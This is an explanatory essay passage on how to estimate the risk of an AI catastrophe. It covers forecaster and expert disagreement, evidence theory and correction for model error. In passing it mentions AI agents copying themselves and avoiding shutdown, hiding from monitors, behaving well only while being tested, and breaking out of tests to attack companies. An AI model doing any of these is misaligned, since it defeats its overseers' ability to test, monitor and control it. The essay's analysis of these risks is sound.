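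The test was not sensitive enough to establish that forecasting skill is irrelevant to estimating existential risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or trends that continued, and the typical participant failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of who would notice the start of something unprecedented. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.3, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy scores. The expected correlation in the data would then be only 0.15, which chance alone can produce in a sample of 169 people.

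More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would count much more heavily against the superforecasters, but it would again test their views on how soon AGI will arrive more than their views on how dangerous AI is.

### Eight weeks with the strongest disagreement

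In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study to find out why the groups disagreed. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 "sceptical" participants (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" ones, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with knowledge of AI. The organisers chose the sceptics from people who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the concerned group from people they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance.

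Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and had one-to-one video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely converged.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
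| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Of the two pairs of figures in circulation, 0.1% and 25% are the medians from the start of the study, and 0.12% and 20% are the medians from the end. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), in *Risk Analysis*, covers the same project, so it does not add a second group of participants. The 0.38% and 3% from the earlier tournament are different estimates from a larger group of people, who were asked only about extinction or near-extinction.

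The gap between 0.12% and 20% is partly due to the organisers recruiting people who disagreed strongly, so the 20% is not a typical AI expert's estimate. The closest estimates from the two groups were 2% and 2.4%.

The debate also did not account for all the changes in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to talk about regulation. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Losing control of the future to AI would not count if the population and economy stayed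 above those thresholds. This participant's estimate could therefore fall even if their fear of losing control to AI grew.

### Why the best questions closed so little of the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair from opposite groups, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. (The 22.7 points come from a particular pair of participants, so they don't equal the difference between the two medians.)

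A small reduction in disagreement is less surprising than it looks, because people's current estimates already average over what they would think after each possible result. Suppose Carol gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance and Dev gives it 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that a test will find dangerous capabilities. The expected gap between their estimates after the test is 24 points, the same as now, unless one result would make Dev more worried than Carol.

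To narrow the expected gap between their risk estimates, Carol and Dev usually need a question whose likely answer they disagree about. Suppose Carol thinks a test has a 50% chance of giving the dangerous result, and would move her risk estimate to 30% if it did and 20% if it didn't. Dev gives that result a 10% chance, and would move his estimate to 5.5% or 0.5%. If the true chance of the dangerous result is 30%, halfway between their predictions, the expected gap falls to 21 points. Most of the narrowing would come from Carol lowering her estimate when the dangerous result doesn't occur.

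Such questions were hard to find because the groups often cared about different evidence. The best questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability mattered surprisingly little to either group, although they take up much of the public debate.

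An event can be a poor crux on average and still change minds a great deal if it happens. The attack on Hugging Face that METR investigated in 2026 is closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for than another benchmark record would be. But it was not the formal finding specified in the crux, and nobody has repeated the collaboration to see how the same people would respond.

### Where the groups part ways

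*Why They Disagree* analyzes debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The collaboration settled the definition for its participants, but most of the factual and causal disagreement remained.

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many less common tasks would continue to need people.

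They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. In the earlier tournament, sceptical teams had argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from spending resources to hunt them down. Teams on the other side replied that AI might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing something else, and that AI might need to succeed only once.

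The sceptics and the concerned participants in the collaboration disagreed widely about whether humanity would survive and recover from an AI disaster, but most of the gap between their forecasts came from disagreement about whether such a disaster would happen. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The concerned estimate was 32 times the sceptical one, compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe. These medians roughly imply that the sceptics thought about one in eight such disasters would become existential, while the concerned group thought more than six in ten would.

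The sceptics' and concerned participants' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) makes this its main point and notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

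That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. It included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, and people might recover from either. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. That is about 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe over the same period, so the broader list of outcomes probably explains much of the apparent agreement.

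### Surveys, wording and who answers

The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, while the research group AI Impacts surveys thousands. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, and almost all of its questions were the same as in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so readers can compare answers over time. Katja Grace, who has led every round, argues in the group's *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. The results below come from the 2023 round, though Grace ran another in 2024.

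The 2023 survey's forecasts show how much wording can matter. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. From the 2022 survey to the 2023 one, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

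Answers to questions about harm also varied with the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such an outcome could be permanent disempowerment, so these answers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

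The answer format alone may greatly change the general public's estimates. A commenter on the tournament's announcement points to a public survey in which estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they gave percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect surprised the team, but that it probably affected the tournament less because most experts had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Commenters also disagreed about whether the odds format or the survey's examples of rare events had lowered the estimates. An experiment that gave experts both formats with the same examples would help settle this.

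Who chooses to answer can also skew a survey. Suppose a quarter of AI researchers are seriously worried about extinction, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to complete a survey. Then 40% of respondents will be seriously worried. A larger sample would not fix this, because worried researchers would still be overrepresented.

The tournament had similar problems. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement treat existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who left might have been either more worried or less worried than those who stayed, so it is hard to say which way their leaving moved the median.

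Forecasts of when AGI will arrive need to be considered separately from these estimates of harm. The institute's newer expert panel, which was running by 2026, tracks predictions of AI progress over time. If its members start to predict AGI sooner, they expect less time to prepare, but they don't necessarily expect more deaths. That also depends on how dangerous they think AGI would be and how much the extra time would have helped.

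### Three explanations for the persistent gap

The collaboration is moderate evidence against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that the two sides had never listened to each other. Participants spent many hours on the subject and could summarise their opponents' arguments well. More time has not helped them agree so far, though it still might.

Weak evidence may partly explain why the two groups remain far apart. The sceptics' 0.12% is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 830 and the concerned group's 20% to odds of 1 to 4, so their odds differ by a factor of about 200. Suppose both groups agree that a new finding is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Under Bayes' rule, the sceptics' estimate should rise to 0.24% and the concerned group's to 33%. Both groups would be updating correctly, but the gap in percentage points would grow and their odds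 would still differ by a factor of about 200. Only overwhelming evidence, or evidence that the groups interpret differently, would bring them together. The sceptics' interest in real demonstrations fits this explanation well.

The two groups started far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants tended to start from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Counting cases cannot settle which of these reference classes fits AI better. If both groups had the same evidence, both starting points could be reasonable only if the uniqueness hypothesis is false.

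The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. A person who thought an argument for a 20% risk had only a 1 in 200 chance of being informative, and saw almost no danger otherwise, would estimate the risk at about 0.1%. The sceptics could argue that a hidden error can easily spoil a long argument, and the concerned group could reply that theory may be the only warning available for an event with no precedent.

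This last difference is the easiest to investigate. Researchers could collect old predictions that relied on multi-step arguments, check how they turned out, and see whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than others. The institute lists the link between trust in theory and forecasting accuracy as an open question. A good record for such arguments would give the sceptics a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, and a poor record would give the concerned group a reason to lower theirs.

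None of these explanations justifies averaging the two groups' estimates. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which is close to some widely quoted estimates of AI risk, but it would fall to about 5% if the institute had recruited three times as many sceptics. The gap may be more useful as a sign of how little the evidence settles, which evidence theory can represent. Future agreement could also be hard to interpret, because one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If all the forecasters move towards 5% by 2030, researchers will need to find out whether new evidence persuaded the forecasters or they followed one another.

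## Belief and plausibility as alternatives to a single probability

A person who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance may have a great deal of evidence or hardly any, and the number alone doesn't show which. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

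You know that one of the die's six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a star on the next roll to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this the belief. Two faces definitely don't have stars, but the other four could, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you have to name a single probability, 1/3 is reasonable, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

If you had seen all six faces of another die, and two had stars, you would also give a probability of 1/3. But the belief and plausibility would both be 1/3 too, because you would have nothing left to learn about the faces. Turning over the first die could change your estimate to anything from 1/6 to 4/6.

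Even the 1/3 depends on assuming that the unseen faces resemble the ones you have seen. If you thought each unseen face was equally likely to be a star or a blank, you would put the probability of a star at 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or about 42%.

### Assigning evidence to ignorance

The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics of belief and plausibility in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it into a general theory in a 1976 book. In this theory, known as evidence theory or Dempster–Shafer theory, an analyst divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among sets of possible outcomes. For AI catastrophe there are three shares. C is the mass assigned to catastrophe, N the mass assigned to no catastrophe, and I the mass that supports neither one over the other, which represents ignorance. Lohn writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. Then:

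belief in catastrophe = C

plausibility of catastrophe = C + I = 1 − N

The triplet for a star on the first die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

In ordinary probability, any probability that doesn't support a claim counts against it. Lohn shows why this can be awkward with the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt with a mass of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man. The triplet for his guilt is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2].

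Tonn and Stiefel considered a method of this kind, called "evidential reasoning". In an example from Beard and colleagues, an assessor judges that humanity's ability to adapt to environmental change gives a 30% probability that it will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it will not. As a triplet for extinction, this is [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], so the belief is 10% and the plausibility is 70%. The assessor does the same for every other piece of evidence and combines the results. Each judgement should reflect only that piece of evidence, not the assessor's prior beliefs, so that others can check it separately.

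### Two experts and two rules

Lohn uses two invented experts to show how to combine evidence. Expert A is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe, and Expert B is 20% confident. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will occur.

Either way, the analyst multiplies each of A's shares by each of B's. If one share supports catastrophe and the other supports neither outcome, the product counts as support for catastrophe. If the two shares support opposite outcomes, the product counts as conflict.

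| A's share | B's share | Product counts as | If the remainder is ignorance | If the remainder is confidence in no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 |
| Catastrophe | Ignorance | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Ignorance | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Ignorance | Ignorance | Ignorance | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0 |
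| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Conflict | 0 | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Conflict | 0 | 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |

If the remainder is ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. The plausibility is 1, since neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

If the remainder is confidence in no catastrophe, the conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29, and the answer depends on how the analyst handles it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, so the belief is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Because no ignorance remains, the plausibility is also 0.042.

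The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed adding the conflict to ignorance instead. Under Yager's rule the triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. In *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Sentz and Ferson (2002) call this rule "epistemologically honest" because it doesn't hide disagreement by rescaling.

The two rules give similar answers when there is little conflict. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats both experts as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. The experts' triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule then gives a combined belief of 7.8% and a plausibility of 58%, while Yager's gives 7.6% and 59%.

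### Testing the 4.2%

It seems strange that experts who say 15% and 20% should produce a combined figure of 4.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and then saw independent evidence. A's final odds are 15 to 85, so A's evidence must have multiplied the starting odds of 1 to 1 by about 0.18. B's evidence must have multiplied them by 0.25. Both experts found evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined odds are:

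1 × (15/85) × (20/80) ≈ 0.044, a probability of 4.2%

Suppose instead that both started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. To reach 15%, A must have found evidence that multiplied the odds by about 17.5. To reach 20%, B must have found evidence that multiplied them by about 24.8. Together, these give:

(1/99) × 17.5 × 24.8 ≈ 4.4, a probability of about 81%

The same 15% estimate is evidence against catastrophe if the expert giving it began at 50%, but evidence for catastrophe if the expert began at 1%. Dempster's rule, applied directly to the experts' stated probabilities, treats every figure below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges in a footnote that ignorance effectively acts as a prior of 50%.

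This is a good reason to follow evidential reasoning's instruction to leave prior beliefs out. Someone who moved from 1% to 15% would report the evidence alone as about [0.95, 0.05, 0], and the analyst would add the 1% prior once, as a separate triplet. Dempster's rule would then give 81% as well. But people who state a probability of catastrophe normally include their prior without saying what it was.

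The 81% figure also holds only if the experts have independent evidence. AI researchers often read the same papers, benchmark results and incident reports. If A and B both began at 1% and raised their estimates because of the same report, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts that report twice. Their combined estimate should probably stay close to 15% or 20%. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for shared evidence. With two outcomes, no ignorance and equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 17%.

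Counting shared evidence more than once distorts the result more as the group grows. Suppose ten experts read one report and all put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the analyst treats it as belief that no catastrophe will occur, the rule gives about 1 in 34 million. Neither figure sensibly summarizes ten people who agree on 15% for the same reason. Before using either combination rule, an analyst needs to find out what each expert originally believed and what evidence changed their mind.

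### How 0.1% and 25% can go with equal belief

Lohn also applies the theory to the adversarial collaboration whose sceptical and concerned groups began with medians of 0.1% and 25%. He converts a triplet into a probability by comparing the evidence for a catastrophe with the evidence against it:

p = C / (C + N)

The two groups could then have exactly the same belief in catastrophe.

| Group | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
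|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

Here the groups agree that there is very little direct evidence of a coming catastrophe, but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. If that is the real disagreement, the concerned group would learn little from another frightening scenario. It would be more useful to ask the sceptics why they think they have so much evidence that AI will be safe.

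Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the participants' comments suggest it is probably wrong. The concerned group presumably counted past extinctions caused by more intelligent species as evidence for a catastrophe. The 250-fold difference also depends on the conversion formula. An analyst who split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would get about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group from the same triplets.

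A probability can't be converted back into a triplet without more information. With Lohn's formula, 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case, 70% in the second and 99.7% in the third. The expert may also have meant by "25% chance" that a quarter of the evidence supports a catastrophe and the rest is ignorance, which would be [0.25, 0, 0.75].

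Asking one more question can settle it, as long as the expert understands the terms and uses Lohn's formula. For example, a probability of 25% and a plausibility of 70% imply that N = 0.3, C = 0.1 and I = 0.6. Lohn has simpler advice for policymakers, which is to keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. These questions would be easy to add to a survey, though Lohn had not yet seen anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk.

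### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so the rule multiplies their probabilities for it, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and counts the remaining 0.9999 as conflict. It then discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the belief in a tumour becomes 0.0001 / 0.0001, or 100%, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

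The same thing could happen with AI. If one expert gives [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another rules out catastrophe with [0, 1, 0], Dempster's rule gives [0, 1, 0], so the first expert's near-certainty of catastrophe has no effect on the result.

Defenders of the rule can reply that Bayes' rule also gives a tumour 100% if the three diagnoses start out equally likely, because each doctor has called the other's diagnosis impossible. The problem comes from accepting those zero probabilities. If the analyst instead treats each doctor as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, meningitis and concussion each get a belief of about 47%, and the tumour gets 1%.

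This is a good reply, but a reader who sees only the final triplet still can't tell that the experts disagreed. Yager's rule would assign 99.99% to ignorance in the doctors' case, which signals a problem but doesn't separate disagreement from missing knowledge. An analyst could publish the amount of conflict next to the result. In Lohn's example it was 29%, high enough that a reader should want to know why the experts disagreed.

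### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop Bayesian networks, raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, while people making decisions usually want the probability that the claim is true.

In one of his examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief alone might pay Mary for this information, although it can't improve Paul's chances.

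The theorist Philippe Smets proposed a way around this, described in Denœux's (2018) review of the field, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. People would hold their opinions as masses but, before acting, convert them into ordinary probabilities by dividing each share of ignorance equally among the outcomes it covers. Paul would then have a 50% chance both before and after Mary spoke.

However, the resulting probability depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Someone with no evidence who gives each outcome equal probability would put AI catastrophe at 50% if the options were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but at 67% if they were "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "no catastrophe".

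Pearl also shows that masses are bad at representing conditional opinions. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a company would catch an AI agent copying itself if the agent ran on the company's own servers, and 70% sure if it ran on a customer's. Even if she has no idea where the agent will run, she should be at least 70% sure that the company would catch it. But the usual way of turning these opinions into masses multiplies the two figures and gives 63%. This is a serious weakness when assessing AI risk, because people often give estimates that depend on whether a certain kind of system exists or a certain policy is in force.

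Pearl does accept that belief functions are a rich language for describing evidence, close to how people naturally summarise what they have observed, and Lohn cites this in defence of the approach. Their positions are compatible if analysts use triplets mainly to record and discuss evidence, and are much more careful about calculating a final answer from them.

### Accuracy and decisions

Nobody has shown that people can give accurate beliefs and plausibilities for events like an AI catastrophe. Lohn concedes that these may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities and checking their calibration. Beliefs and plausibilities are also harder to score. If an expert gives a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, neither outcome would count much against the estimate. A scoring method would need to penalise unnecessarily wide gaps,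 or experts could protect their records by always claiming ignorance.

Lohn replies that it may sometimes be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true, as with the witness. He also says the main purpose is to understand and communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. That is a reasonable defence of the two extra questions, but a weaker defence of the combination rules, because their output looks like a measurement.

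A regulator can't decide what to do from a belief and a plausibility alone. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, notes that Shafer's theory has no formal procedure for making decisions, and that any procedure needs a further assumption when information is missing. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, so a cautious regulator who used the plausibility would buy the safeguard, but one who used the belief would not. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 17.5% and Lohn's formula gives 4.2%, so regulators using these two methods would also disagree. Denœux reviews many such rules, including some that let the decision-maker choose a degree of pessimism.

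### Intervals and ratings of knowledge

Simpler tools provide much of the benefit of belief and plausibility. On a yes-or-no question, a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% give a reader the same two numbers as a probability interval of 3% to 32%. Theories of imprecise probability allow such ranges, often by representing an opinion as a set of probabilities. An analyst can update every probability in the set with Bayes' rule. If we know only that A and B both started somewhere between 1% and 50%, and that their evidence was independent, their combined estimate lies between 4.2% and 81%. The width of this interval correctly reflects how much the estimate depends on their starting point.

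Wilson and colleagues suggest explaining intervals with familiar chance events. If an AI catastrophe has a probability between 0.1% and 25%, the low end is about the chance of getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin, and the high end is the chance of getting two in a row. But a reader can't tell from the interval whether it is wide because experts disagree or because none of them knows much.

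The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means at least 90%, "unlikely" means 33% or less, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 1% or less. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, which authors choose based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. Unless they state otherwise, a likelihood term implies at least high confidence. People assessing AI risk who followed this convention would often have to report low confidence and give no likelihood. If they did use the likelihood scale, "unlikely" would cover both 0.1% and 25%, so they would still need numbers.

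Risk scientist Terje Aven argues that probability should not be part of the definition of risk. He and Ortwin Renn define risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something people value. Probability is then one way to describe the uncertainty, and an assessor should also rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Aven and Roger Flage base this rating on whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there are enough reliable data, whether experts agree, and whether people understand the processes involved.

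An estimate of existential catastrophe from AI would do badly on all four. Wilson and colleagues point out that a weak rating doesn't mean the assessment is poor, because a careful assessor with little data may do better work than a careless one with plenty. They also report some consensus that such ratings are more informative and trustworthy than other ways of qualifying a probability.

If almost every estimate of AI catastrophe gets a weak rating, though, the ratings can't help anyone choose between estimates of 0.1% and 25%. They would be more useful for the separate steps of a risk model. An assessor might have moderate knowledge of how often an AI agent hides from monitors in tests, but weak knowledge of whether society would recover if an agent took control of vital infrastructure.

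## When the argument behind the number may be wrong

An assessor who rates the knowledge behind an estimate as weak warns readers about the number but leaves it unchanged. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to change it. They argue that a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Model error is the possibility that the argument or model behind a probability is itself wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

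P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The possibility that the report is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. Even if the report contained a supposed proof that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be 1 in 100,000.

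A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many papers that contain errors are never retracted. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most of those were rounding or copying errors, which would rarely overturn a safety argument, so 11% is probably too high an estimate of P(not A).

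Larger mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend estimating separately how likely it is that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough.

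### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues were writing about two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a particle of "strange matter" that converted the planet into more strange matter. Physicists replied with Hut and Rees's argument from natural collisions, and pointed out that the Moon and stars have survived such collisions too.

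This reply needed more work for strange matter, because a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would usually fly off at great speed, while one made in a head-on collision in a collider could move slowly enough to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 analysis therefore estimated how many such particles would form in space and end up inside new stars. It then used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

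Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. The stated risk would then double if the chance of disaster, given a flawed analysis, were only 1 in 1.5 million.

Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom reported that the safety argument had not allowed for the anthropic shadow. After correcting for it, they estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat the omission as a proven flaw in an important safety case. But if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the original argument may not have needed this correction.

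The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, included backup arguments in case its first was wrong. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when made in a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays, and it seems that black holes that lost their charge quickly would also evaporate. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

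Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A reader who saw even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the whole case could accept that as the overall risk only if they put the risk, if the case is flawed, below 10⁻³⁶. Ord and colleagues set a much weaker requirement. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with the same chance of a flaw and a world population of 6.5 billion, the risk if the case is flawed must be below 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had given a good argument for a figure that low.

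### Correcting estimates of AI risk

Allowing for error doesn't always raise an estimate. It raises a figure of one in a billion because almost any alternative is higher, and it lowers very high figures for the same reason. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument is 60% likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. The reader's estimate should be:

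0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 1% = 30.4%

Most of the 30% comes from the argument itself, so a critic should concentrate on the 60% and the 50%. In the one-in-a-billion report, the 1 in 1,000 mattered far more. That figure is also the hardest to justify, because it is the risk if the best available argument has failed.

Sandberg's blog post *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards* suggests that if an argument is wrong, we should believe roughly what we would have believed without it. For AI, people already disagree about what that starting point is. It can also be wrong, because the way an argument fails may be evidence about the risk. For example, a company might call a new model safe because it passed every test. If somebody made a spreadsheet error, the risk is about what it seemed before the tests. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well only while taking them, the risk is much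 higher. If the spreadsheet error has a 3% probability and leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000, while the deception has a 1% probability and leaves a risk of 1 in 100, the deception contributes 97% of the added risk, although it is less likely.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises people who distrust every specific story about AI catastrophe but still assume a minimum risk of 1% or 5%. Sandberg makes a similar point with demons. If you give even 1% weight to the view of people who are sure that a summoned demon army could end the world, you end up with a 1% risk from demons. He thinks we can discount the idea heavily, partly because if it were true, we should have seen smaller events, such as somebody summoning a single demon on camera. AI risk is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because AI agents have already broken out of tests and attacked real companies.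 But those incidents don't justify choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

Ord and colleagues also consider whether their method would forbid every action, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own argument could be wrong. In one of their examples, the correction raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong should still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

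### More than one argument

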